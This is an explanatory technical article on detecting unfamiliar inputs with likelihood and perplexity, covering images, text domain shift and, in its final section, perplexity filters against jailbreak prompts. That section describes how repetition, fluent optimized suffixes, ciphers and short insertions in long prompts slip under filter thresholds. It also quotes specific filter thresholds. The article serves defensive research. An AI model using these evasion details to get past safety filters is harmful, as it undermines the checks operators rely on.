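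If a perfect model of the first coin scores flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the average surprisal is 854 bits (722 of entropy and 132 of divergence), which is 117 bits below the average for the familiar coin. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that such a gap can also affect individual inputs. If the gap between the averages is $\mu$ and the variances of the two log-likelihoods add up to $\sigma^2$, a random strange input receives a higher probability than a random familiar one with a chance of at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. For the two coins this bound is 99%, so a detector that flags high surprisal has an AUROC of at most 0.01.

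### Which explanations apply to text?

Everything so far applies to text, because the decomposition holds for discrete data and the coin flips are a discrete sequence. Researchers have proposed other causes, but not all of them apply to language models.

**The choice of prior.** Flows and VAEs usually map images to a simple distribution with a single peak, called the prior. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) argues that this is a bad match for data that comes in clusters, such as trousers and sneakers, because the model may give a high likelihood to the space between them. In a two-dimensional test, points between two clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87 with a one-peak prior, close to the −3.25 of the training data. With a two-peak prior, their average fell to −40.11. But a model trained only on trousers,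 where a single peak matched a single cluster, still gave handwritten digits too high a likelihood. The choice of prior also can't explain the failure of PixelCNN and doesn't apply to language models, because both predict pixels or tokens directly and have no such prior.

**Low-level texture.** *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that flows learn how neighboring pixels go together, which is much the same in all images. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) tested how much such local patterns matter by training two PixelCNNs, one that could use all earlier pixels and one that could use only those within three rows or columns. The full model did better on CIFAR-10, at 3.12 bits per dimension compared with 3.25, but both scored 2.13 on house numbers.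 What the full model had learned about the larger structure of photographs did not change its score on images without that structure.

Text also has local regularities, such as spelling and common phrases, so an unfamiliar passage may share many easy predictions with familiar ones. DNA is closer to text than images are because it is a sequence of discrete letters. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a model to predict the next letter in the DNA of ten classes of bacteria. Its likelihoods separated those classes from ones discovered later with an AUROC of only 0.626. Much of the variation in likelihood came from the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which is a poor guide to whether the bacterium is familiar.

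One possible cause is estimation error. If house numbers never occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, a perfect model would give them zero probability and therefore infinite surprisal. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that the finite scores of real models suggest a poor fit. In a simple example from *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019), a bell curve fitted to data peaks at zero, although zero is very unusual in the data. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) adds that many different models can fit the training data equally well, so any one model's likelihoods are unreliable away from that data. The failure of the five-model average suggests that this isn't the whole problem. Estimation error certainly affects language models, which give some probability to every possible string, including many that nobody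 would write. But the coin example shows that even a perfect model can give a high probability to outputs from a strange source, as long as the familiar source could also produce them.

A probability density depends on how the data is represented, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 meter, and every length is equally likely. Measured by side, all cubes have the same density. Measured by volume, a cube of side $s$ has density $1/(3s^2)$, so a 10-centimeter cube has 100 times the density of a 1-meter cube. Both models describe the same cubes perfectly. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of representation can produce almost any ranking of the inputs by density.

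This argument doesn't apply directly to text, because renaming discrete outcomes doesn't change their probabilities. However, Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices such as tokenization can have a similar effect. Tokenization partly explains GPT-2's low perplexity on Russian text, described earlier.

### Repetition in text

Repetitive text is the closest equivalent to a single-color image. Suppose a 20-token sentence has a surprisal of 80 bits the first time it appears and 2 bits each time it is repeated. A prompt with 50 copies has 1,000 tokens and a total surprisal of 178 bits, or about 0.18 bits per token, compared with 4 for the sentence alone. The prompt is very odd, but a filter that flags high perplexity would rank it among the most normal inputs.

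If the source only repeats the sentence, its entropy is zero after the first copy, so the 2 bits for each later copy are all divergence. The divergence is small because a language model bases its predictions on the context, which already contains the sentence. This is why repetitive text has very low perplexity, as noted earlier.

### Repair 1: flag surprisal that is too low

The obvious remedy is to flag inputs on both sides of the expected value. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a statistical test for a batch of inputs:

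1. Average the model's surprisal over the training data, as an estimate of its entropy.
2. Average the surprisal over the new batch and take the absolute difference from that estimate.
3. Draw many batches of the same size from familiar data that the model didn't train on, and compute the same difference for each.
4. Flag the new batch if its difference is larger than 99% of those.

With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two images of house numbers and every batch of ten, at a false positive rate of about 1%. It did much worse when the average surprisal of the strange data was close to the expected value. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters. With a Glow trained on faces, the average surprisal of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the expected value than that of new faces, so no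 threshold on that distance could have worked.

A filter usually has to judge one input at a time, which is harder. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tried a simple two-sided score on single images. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the score raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.845 but lowered it for faces from 0.621 to 0.458. The faces' surprisal was only slightly too high, and the score also penalized photographs whose surprisal was slightly too low.

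The test would catch the repeated sentence, whose 0.18 bits per token is far below normal. But text from many genres has a wide range of normal surprisals, and a strange input within that range would pass. The test also ignores order, so 600 heads followed by 400 tails would pass with exactly the expected 971 bits. Wang, Dai and colleagues give a similar example and propose checking whether a model's prediction errors are correlated, which they should not be on familiar data. With a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, this check detected faces with an AUROC of 0.97 and house numbers with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.77 and 0.69 for a two-sided score.

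### Repair 2: correct for complexity

Serrà and colleagues instead tried to remove the effect of simplicity. They first showed how large it was by averaging the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, which raised the likelihood at each step. They then compressed images from many datasets with ordinary lossless compressors, such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, compressed size and log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.90 or stronger.

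Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the surprisal, both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A high score means that the input is harder for the model to predict than its complexity suggests. For the coin flips, a simple compressor could record the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits, and then which of the sequences with that number occurred. All heads takes 10 bits, and an ordinary sequence with 600 heads takes about 976. Subtracting these from the model's bits gives scores of 737 − 10 = 727 for all heads and 971 − 976 = −5 for the ordinary sequence, so all heads now stands out. A run of 600 heads followed by 400 tails still scores −5, because this compressor, like the model, ignores order.

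The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, using a compressor called FLIF.

| Strange images | Glow, surprisal | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, surprisal | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
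| TinyImageNet (varied objects) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction almost eliminated the failures on simple images, but it helped much less with photographs of other objects and in one case made detection worse. Some of those photographs show the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, so they are not entirely strange.

The result can also depend heavily on the compressor. With a Glow model trained on clothing images, the corrected score detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.997 using FLIF, 0.841 using PNG and 0.493 using JPEG2000. Wang, Dai and colleagues found other failures. With a model trained on TinyImageNet, the corrected score detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.93 for a two-sided score. The same correction works for text with a text compressor, and some tests of whether a text was in a model's training data use it.

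### Repair 3: compare two models

A compressor implicitly assigns probability $2^{-L}$ to an input that compresses to $L$ bits. The complexity correction is therefore a likelihood ratio, the two-model comparison introduced earlier. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes several repairs as the same likelihood-ratio test, each with a different stand-in for the unknown distribution of strange inputs.

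Ren and colleagues trained the second model for the purpose. They assume that an input has a background part, such as the black area around a digit, and a part specific to the familiar data. Their background model $p_0$ has the same design as the main model $p$ but trains on damaged copies of the data, typically with 10% to 20% of the values replaced at random. This destroys the specific patterns and leaves the general statistics. The score is

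$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

and a low value suggests a strange input. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels out.

For a model trained on images of clothing, this raised the AUROC for handwritten digits from 0.089 to 0.994. The plain likelihood had mostly reflected how much of each image was black. For house numbers scored by a CIFAR-10 model, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.93. On DNA it rose less, from 0.626 to 0.755, but was still higher than the 0.695 of an ensemble of 20 classifiers. At a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rate on DNA was 47%. Ren and colleagues also chose the amount of damage using other strange data, which an operator may not have.

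Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain why ratios help. Averaged over inputs from $q$, the source's entropy appears in both terms and cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\mathrm{LLR}(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The likelihood ratio measures how much closer the source is to the main model than to the background model. It also doesn't depend on the units, because a change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor.

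The formula also shows how a ratio can fail. Strange inputs can score high if they are even further from the background model than from the main one. Suppose the background model for the 60% coin is a fair coin, which gives every sequence 1,000 bits. All heads then scores 1,000 − 737 = 263, while an ordinary sequence scores only 29. The ratio ranks all heads as more familiar, as plain likelihood does, because the background model contributes the same 1,000 bits to every score and so cannot change the ranking.

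*Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting a background model's log-likelihood improves the gap between the average scores of familiar and strange data only if the background model gives strange data a higher average log-likelihood than familiar data. That is likely for house numbers, which are simple. When strange data is more complex than familiar data, the subtraction can remove a difference that plain likelihood would have detected. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on artificially damaged inputs fail on certain datasets.

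Le Lan and Dinh conclude that choosing a background model means guessing what strange inputs will be like. They cite a proof that no test can do better than chance against every possible alternative. For a fine-tuned language model, the same model before fine-tuning is a convenient background model.

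## Can perplexity detect text from a new domain or topic?

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A book review would be unfamiliar, but the labels would still apply, and reviewers praise books in much the same words. A refund request would be a bigger problem because neither label fits. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) calls a change of style or domain that leaves the labels intact a **background shift**, and the arrival of new classes a **semantic shift**. The paper's experiments suggest that perplexity is better than a classifier's confidence at detecting background shift but worse at detecting semantic shift.

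### Why confidence ignores the background

Arora and colleagues divide a text $x$ into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the label $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, which don't. In film reviews, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. If the two sets of features are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label as

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

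The factor $p(\phi_b \mid y)$ has the same value for every label, so it has no effect on how the classifier divides its probability among them. The surprisal of the text keeps both parts:

$$-\log p(x) = -\log p(\phi_s) - \log p(\phi_b)$$

Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and "beautifully" occurs in 4% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones, while "movie" occurs in 10% of both kinds and "book" in 0.1% of both. If we look only at these words, a review with "beautifully" and "movie" has an 80% chance of being positive. Replacing "movie" with "book" leaves the chance at 80% but raises the combined surprisal of the two words from 8.6 to 15.3 bits.

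Perplexity averages over every word, which is a disadvantage when only the topic changes, because a new class may affect just a few words. Arora and colleagues tested this argument on artificial data, where they knew the true distributions and could rule out estimation error. A classifier's confidence was generally better than perplexity at detecting semantic shifts, but it didn't improve as the background shift grew.

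### Fourteen pairs of datasets

For each pair of real datasets, they fine-tuned two small models on the familiar dataset. A RoBERTa classifier supplied the confidence scores, and GPT-2 supplied the perplexities. The table gives AUROCs for eight of the 14 pairs. SST-2 contains short extracts from film reviews, IMDB full film reviews, and Yelp reviews of businesses. The task in SNLI, MNLI and RTE is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

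| Familiar text | New text | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence | Change in classifier's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 | −0.1 |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| RTE | SNLI | Background | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |
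| Five news categories | Other news categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Other Wikipedia categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | |

Perplexity did better than confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all except MNLI to RTE, and confidence did better on both semantic shifts. Two pairs are not much evidence, but a controlled test gave similar results. As Arora and colleagues moved more news categories from the familiar set to the new one, confidence got better at telling the sets apart. Perplexity improved when they instead added longer passages of unrelated text to film reviews, using Wikipedia text for the familiar set and online comments for the new one.

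The best scores partly reflect easy test sets. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews, but those in SST-2 are a sentence or two long, while those in IMDB are full paragraphs. A simple classifier that counted words, trained on labeled examples from both datasets in a pair, separated every background pair with an AUROC of at least 0.967. Perplexity also did much worse on some pairs when it had to catch nearly all of the new text. For example, a detector tuned on IMDB had to flag 70% of IMDB reviews to catch 95% of Yelp reviews.

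A background shift may not reduce a classifier's accuracy. The classifier trained on SST-2 was 93.8% accurate on SST-2 and 94.4% accurate on Yelp, so a perplexity filter would have rejected thousands of reviews that the classifier could label correctly. Confidence looks like a poor detector in this case because the classifier's high confidence was justified. Perplexity was also high in the shift from SNLI to RTE, but accuracy fell by 22.6 points there, so a warning would have been useful.

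Swapping the training domain and the new domain also changes how well detection works, as it did for images. Arora and colleagues compared five genres within MNLI. A model tuned on fiction detected articles from the magazine *Slate* with an AUROC of 0.816, but a model tuned on *Slate* detected fiction with an AUROC of 0.606.

### Repetition and small edits

Both methods did much worse on "challenge sets", which researchers build to expose a model's weaknesses. In one, the phrase "and true is true" appears five times at the end of the first sentence of each MNLI pair. Perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.196 for telling these from ordinary MNLI examples, because the repeated phrase made the text more predictable. In another, the second sentence was almost a copy of the first, with one word replaced by its opposite. The AUROC fell to 0.045, meaning the detector ranked nearly all the altered examples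 as more normal than the originals. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past such a filter. As described earlier, repetition also lowers perplexity in models much larger than the older GPT-2 model they used.

Small edits were also hard to detect. The AUROC was 0.439 for a single misspelled word and 0.424 when "and true is true" appeared only once. For film reviews that people had minimally rewritten to reverse the verdict, perplexity reached 0.535 and confidence 0.637. The exception was HANS, a set of sentences built from templates, which perplexity detected with an AUROC of 0.983, while confidence reached only 0.550. The classifier had learned that sentences with many words in common usually agree, and HANS consists of cases where that shortcut fails.

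### Comparing a tuned model with its base

A company that has fine-tuned a language model on its own documents usually still has access to the base model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text by the ratio of the probabilities the two models give it. In logarithms this is

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

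and a high score suggests unfamiliar text. It is the background-model ratio from the previous section with its sign reversed.

Every background model relies on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs will be like. Zhang and colleagues note that using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that these inputs are equally likely to be any string of characters. Most strings of characters are gibberish, while an off-topic input is usually ordinary language. A base model trained on a huge and varied collection of text approximates ordinary language better.

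For example, suppose a long contract has a surprisal of 1,700 bits under a model tuned on contracts and 2,000 bits under the base model. A short joke has 22 bits under the tuned model and 20 under the base. Plain likelihood ranks the joke as far more familiar because it is short. The log-likelihood ratio, computed here as the tuned model's surprisal minus the base model's, is −300 bits for the contract and +2 for the joke, so it correctly ranks the contract as more familiar.

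The table shows AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. 20 Newsgroups contains posts from online discussion groups, SNIPS contains commands to a voice assistant, and CLINC150 contains 150 kinds of requests.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS, five kinds of command | SNIPS, two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
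| CLINC150 | Requests of other kinds | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Legitimate Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

In the first row, plain likelihood does worse than perplexity would, because newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 extracts and a long text has a low total probability whatever it is about. Arora and colleagues had the same problem when IMDB was familiar and SST-2 was new. Total probability had an AUROC near 0, while perplexity, which averages over tokens, reached 0.969. The ratio therefore probably beats perplexity by less than it beats likelihood. The rows for SNIPS and CLINC150 are more informative, because the familiar and new requests come from the same collection and differ mainly in what the user wants. On CLINC150, a method that also used the labels of the familiar requests did better than the ratio, with an AUROC of 0.982.

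The base model is a poor stand-in for a model of text-message spam. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, so the base model also gives their messages high surprisal, and subtracting that surprisal removes some of the evidence that the text is unusual. When Zhang and colleagues tuned this second model on actual spam, the AUROC rose from 0.866 to 1.000, but operators can do this only for kinds of input they have already seen.

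Short questions are even harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 tuned on math problems, with general-knowledge questions from two datasets. The ratio's AUROCs for distinguishing these from math problems were 0.214 and 0.130, well below chance. They then let the tuned model answer each question and scored the answer instead. This often helps because a specialized model answers off-topic questions strangely. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, for example, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered 30. Scoring the answers raised the two AUROCs to 0.638 and 0.614. For a model tuned on legal text, the same change raised them from 0.246 and 0.387 to 0.908 and 0.888. However, the system has to generate an answer before it can decide whether to reject the question.

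### Distance in the model's representations

The feature distance described earlier for images also works on text. A detector measures how far a new text's internal representation $z$ is from those of familiar texts. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average familiar representation and $\Sigma$ describes how the familiar ones vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction where familiar texts vary little.

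Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, applied this method to RoBERTa without any fine-tuning. With 20 Newsgroups as the familiar text, the AUROC was 1.000 for six of seven other datasets and 0.990 for the seventh. With IMDB as the familiar text and SST-2 as the new one, it was 0.996. But when they split one news dataset by category, it was only 0.550. The model's representations form a separate cluster for each domain, but topics within a domain overlap. Fine-tuning the model to classify the familiar news categories separated the topics and raised the AUROC to 0.877. It also made changes of domain harder to detect, because unfamiliar texts now fell between the clusters for familiar classes.

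Results were similar for larger models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance detected new domains with AUROCs of at least 0.99 at every size. For new kinds of banking request, its AUROC was 0.896 with the smallest model and 0.951 with the largest. Confidence in the most likely class detected these requests much less well, with AUROCs of 0.720 and 0.823.

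Representations have also outperformed perplexity when it is measured on the model's own output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarize BBC articles and gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The perplexity of its summaries had an AUROC of 0.424 for detecting the new source. A distance score based on the model's representation of the input, corrected with a background collection of web text, reached 0.828.

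Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated the comparison and found output perplexity weak for summaries but competitive for translation. They explain that an article has many good summaries, so the model is uncertain even on familiar articles, whereas a sentence has fewer good translations. However, a detector that works for one model may fail for a similar one. On IT texts, Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.343 for output perplexity, while Hofmann and colleagues reported 0.913. Both groups trained the same type of model on the same English–French data, but with different training settings.

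Hofmann and colleagues also improved the distance measure. Averaging the representations of all tokens can hide a few unusual ones, so their method learns which tokens to weight more heavily. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, this raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.975.

### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a dataset to define familiar text, but the base model may also have seen plenty of text like the "unfamiliar" dataset. Hofmann and colleagues list several obstacles to extending the idea to today's large models: developers often keep the training data secret, the data is so broad that it is hard to find anything outside it, and training has several phases, so it is unclear which one should define familiar text.

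One solution is to train a model on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain almost no typos. Any typo in the model's input is therefore unfamiliar, and the experimenters can vary the number of typos. This gives a clean test, but few deployed models have such narrow training.

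Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, ask instead whether a request is within the job that an operator has given a model. A legal question is outside the scope of a travel assistant, even if its base model was trained on a lot of legal text. An out-of-scope request can therefore be ordinary text, so the base model's perplexity alone is of little use. The detector needs examples of the intended job or a model tuned on them. Shaheen and Mendelson's method tracks how internal features change from layer to layer. They compared it mainly with the tuned-to-base ratio, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It was competitive with the ratio on several narrow tests, but with the smaller model it did much worse on CLINC150, where many different requests activated the same features.

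The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) argues that even extremely large models are limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong on rare cases.

### Does a surprising prompt lead to more errors?

An operator may care more about whether the model will get a prompt wrong than about whether the prompt is unfamiliar. Few studies have directly tested whether input perplexity predicts errors in recent models. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) did so with seven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which had to interpret idioms, metaphors and metonymy, such as "Washington" for the US government. Mi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each model's errors from the probabilities the model gave the tokens of the input sentence.

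They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct. For Qwen2.5-14B, a classifier that used only average log-probability, which carries the same information as perplexity, scored 0 on four of the five datasets. Adding entropy, maximum surprisal and other features raised the score to between 6 and 34 on those four. Measuring the features around the figurative phrase raised it further, to between 12 and 40, but in those tests the datasets marked where the phrase was.

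An F1 of 0 means the classifier detected no errors at its threshold, although log-probability could still rank harder sentences slightly higher. The high scores for small models can also mislead. Three simple baselines all had an F1 of 98.9 for Llama-3.2-1B on one dataset, but a classifier that always predicts an error would get the same score if the model were wrong about 98% of the time.

Averaging over all tokens is part of the reason perplexity can miss unfamiliar content. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measured familiarity by the probability of a statement's key words, because common function words would dominate an average over all tokens. The unfamiliar statements often led to less stable behavior. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) instead used whole-sentence perplexity,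 which failed to separate ambiguous Chinese sentences from clarified versions of similar length and meaning. Context lowered perplexity whether or not it resolved the ambiguity.

In theory, a model can also have low perplexity on an input it handles wrongly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) considers a transformer, the standard type of language model, that has to copy strings of zeros and ones. Suppose it correctly copies every opening stretch of some endless string, with at least 99% confidence in each digit. The paper proves that at every sufficiently large length there is then a string that the model copies wrongly with a perplexity of at most about 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. The proof does not establish how often a user would encounter such a string.

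## Do perplexity filters catch adversarial prompts?

In 2023, perplexity filters caught nearly all the adversarial suffixes that researchers tested them on. They do worse against newer, more fluent suffixes, and they miss jailbreaks written in ordinary prose (jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its rules). They also raise false alarms on code, very short messages and other harmless prompts that have high perplexity under the scoring model.

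### Why automated search produces gibberish

The basic suffix search optimizes only for compliance, so nothing steers it toward text that a person might write. Such text is also a tiny fraction of all possible strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, only about $10^{26}$ of those strings are typical of it.

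Tokens picked uniformly at random from that vocabulary would have an average surprisal of at least $\log 50{,}000$, or 10.8 nats, under any scoring model, because cross-entropy is entropy plus a nonnegative divergence. This corresponds to a perplexity of at least 50,000. Suffixes found by search aren't random, so their perplexity can be lower, but it still tends to be high. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical result as gibberish with high perplexity.

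### The first filters

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 attack prompts with a published search tool and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except some failed outputs that the researchers did not count as attacks.

The simplest filter flags a prompt $x$ if its perplexity is above a threshold $T$:

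$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) > T$$

The threshold with the best F2 score on their data was 997, which scored 87.2 out of 100. F2 is a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms.

To reduce false alarms, they then trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. Length helps because a suffix attack contains a complete request followed by a long suffix, while many ordinary prompts with very high perplexity are only a few words long. The classifier raised the F2 score to 94.2. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, and its scores imply only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. But all these attacks came from the same tool at its default settings, so the classifier may have learned what that tool's prompts look like, including their usual length.

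Jain and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on five chatbots, using each chatbot's own probabilities to score prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. At most 1% of suffix attacks got past the filter, but it also flagged an average of 6.3% of the prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. A threshold based on short, plain requests is probably too strict for the wider range of prompts that people give chatbots.

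These filters are still in use. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for a library of chatbot safeguards, describes one that uses a large version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words. It flags the prompt if either perplexity is above 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that this catches 49 of 50 suffix attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the detection rate follows from that choice. New attacks could have lower perplexity.

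### Odd prompts that are harmless

Alon and Kamfonas also measured the perplexity of nearly 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Some scored ten times higher than the attacks. The highest scores came mainly from single words and short phrases, particularly those containing code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages.

Some one-word messages, such as "Yes" and "Continue", had no perplexity because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from. These messages make sense after the previous turns of a conversation, but a filter that scores each message separately can give a normal reply a very high perplexity.

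NVIDIA warns that its filter is meant only for English and will raise significantly more false alarms on other languages and code. The false positive rate of 0.04% therefore doesn't apply to a programming assistant or a multilingual service. An operator would have to measure the rate on its own traffic, and it could be much higher for some groups of users than for others.

Strange-looking text can also have an ordinary perplexity. Attackers can disguise a request with a simple cipher or encoding. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) applied five of these to about 20,000 prompts and scored the prompts with three small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals. One likely reason is the tokenizer effect that also gives GPT-2 a low perplexity on Russian.

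Zychlinski and Kainan got much better results with a simpler measure, the number of characters in a prompt divided by its number of tokens. Ordinary English has many characters per token because common words have their own tokens, while encoded text has few. With a threshold of just under three characters per token, the measure was at least 99.7% accurate for each of four tokenizers. But ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so they had to add a second tokenizer to tell these languages apart from encoded English.

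### How averaging hides a short insertion

The attacks in the early tests mostly consisted of a short request and a suffix of about 20 tokens, so the suffix made up a large part of the prompt. In a longer prompt, the same suffix has much less effect on the average. Suppose a prompt has 180 tokens of ordinary text with an average surprisal of 3 nats and 20 inserted tokens with an average of 8 nats. The overall average is

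$$\frac{180 \times 3 + 20 \times 8}{200} = 3.5 \text{ nats}$$

The prompt's perplexity is $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, compared with 20 without the insertion. A perplexity of 33 is not suspicious, since GPT-2's perplexity was 73 even for academic writing in the comparison of genres described earlier. The inserted tokens alone have a perplexity of $e^{8}$, or about 2,980, which would exceed any of the thresholds above.

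**Windowed perplexity** addresses this by cutting the prompt into windows of $w$ tokens, computing the perplexity of each and taking the highest:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_w(x) = \max_j \, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i \in W_j} s_i\Big)$$

Here $W_j$ is the set of positions in window $j$, and $s_i$ is the surprisal of token $i$. In the example, a 20-token window that exactly covers the insertion has the full perplexity of 2,980. If the insertion is split evenly between two windows, each averages 5.5 nats per token, and the highest perplexity is only about 245. Windows of 10 tokens avoid this problem because at least one always falls entirely within a 20-token insertion.

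Shorter windows also give a harmless prompt more chances to cross the threshold, and a single unusual name or line of code might be enough to do so. A 200-token prompt divides into 20 windows of 10 tokens. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag about 18% of harmless prompts of that length.

Jain and colleagues tested a filter that scored 10-token windows, setting the threshold at the highest score of any window in the AdvBench requests. The filter caught all the suffix attacks but also flagged an average of 8.9% of ordinary instructions, ranging from 2.5% with ChatGLM as the scoring model to 16% with Guanaco. They concluded that rejecting about one harmless prompt in ten would be "untenable", but that the filter could still help select prompts for further checks.

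### Newer suffixes

Attackers can also optimize for fluency, which lowers the surprisal of the suffix itself. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested filters on 1,012 attack prompts from five families of automated attack, several of which aim for natural-looking text. They compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. They computed the scores with six open chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

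| Scoring model | Whole-prompt AUROC | Best windowed AUROC | Window size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 15 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 10 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 10 |

(The table shows the window size with the highest F1 score for each model. A window of 1 means that the score is simply the highest surprisal of any token.)

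Whole-prompt perplexity did no better than guessing because Alshaalan and Rodrigues had matched the harmless prompts to the attacks on that score. Such matches show that a harmless prompt and an attack can have the same overall perplexity, but the measure could still be useful on ordinary traffic, where the average harmless prompt may be less surprising. Measuring perplexity over windows of the prompt still worked moderately well, so many of these suffixes must contain at least a few surprising tokens.

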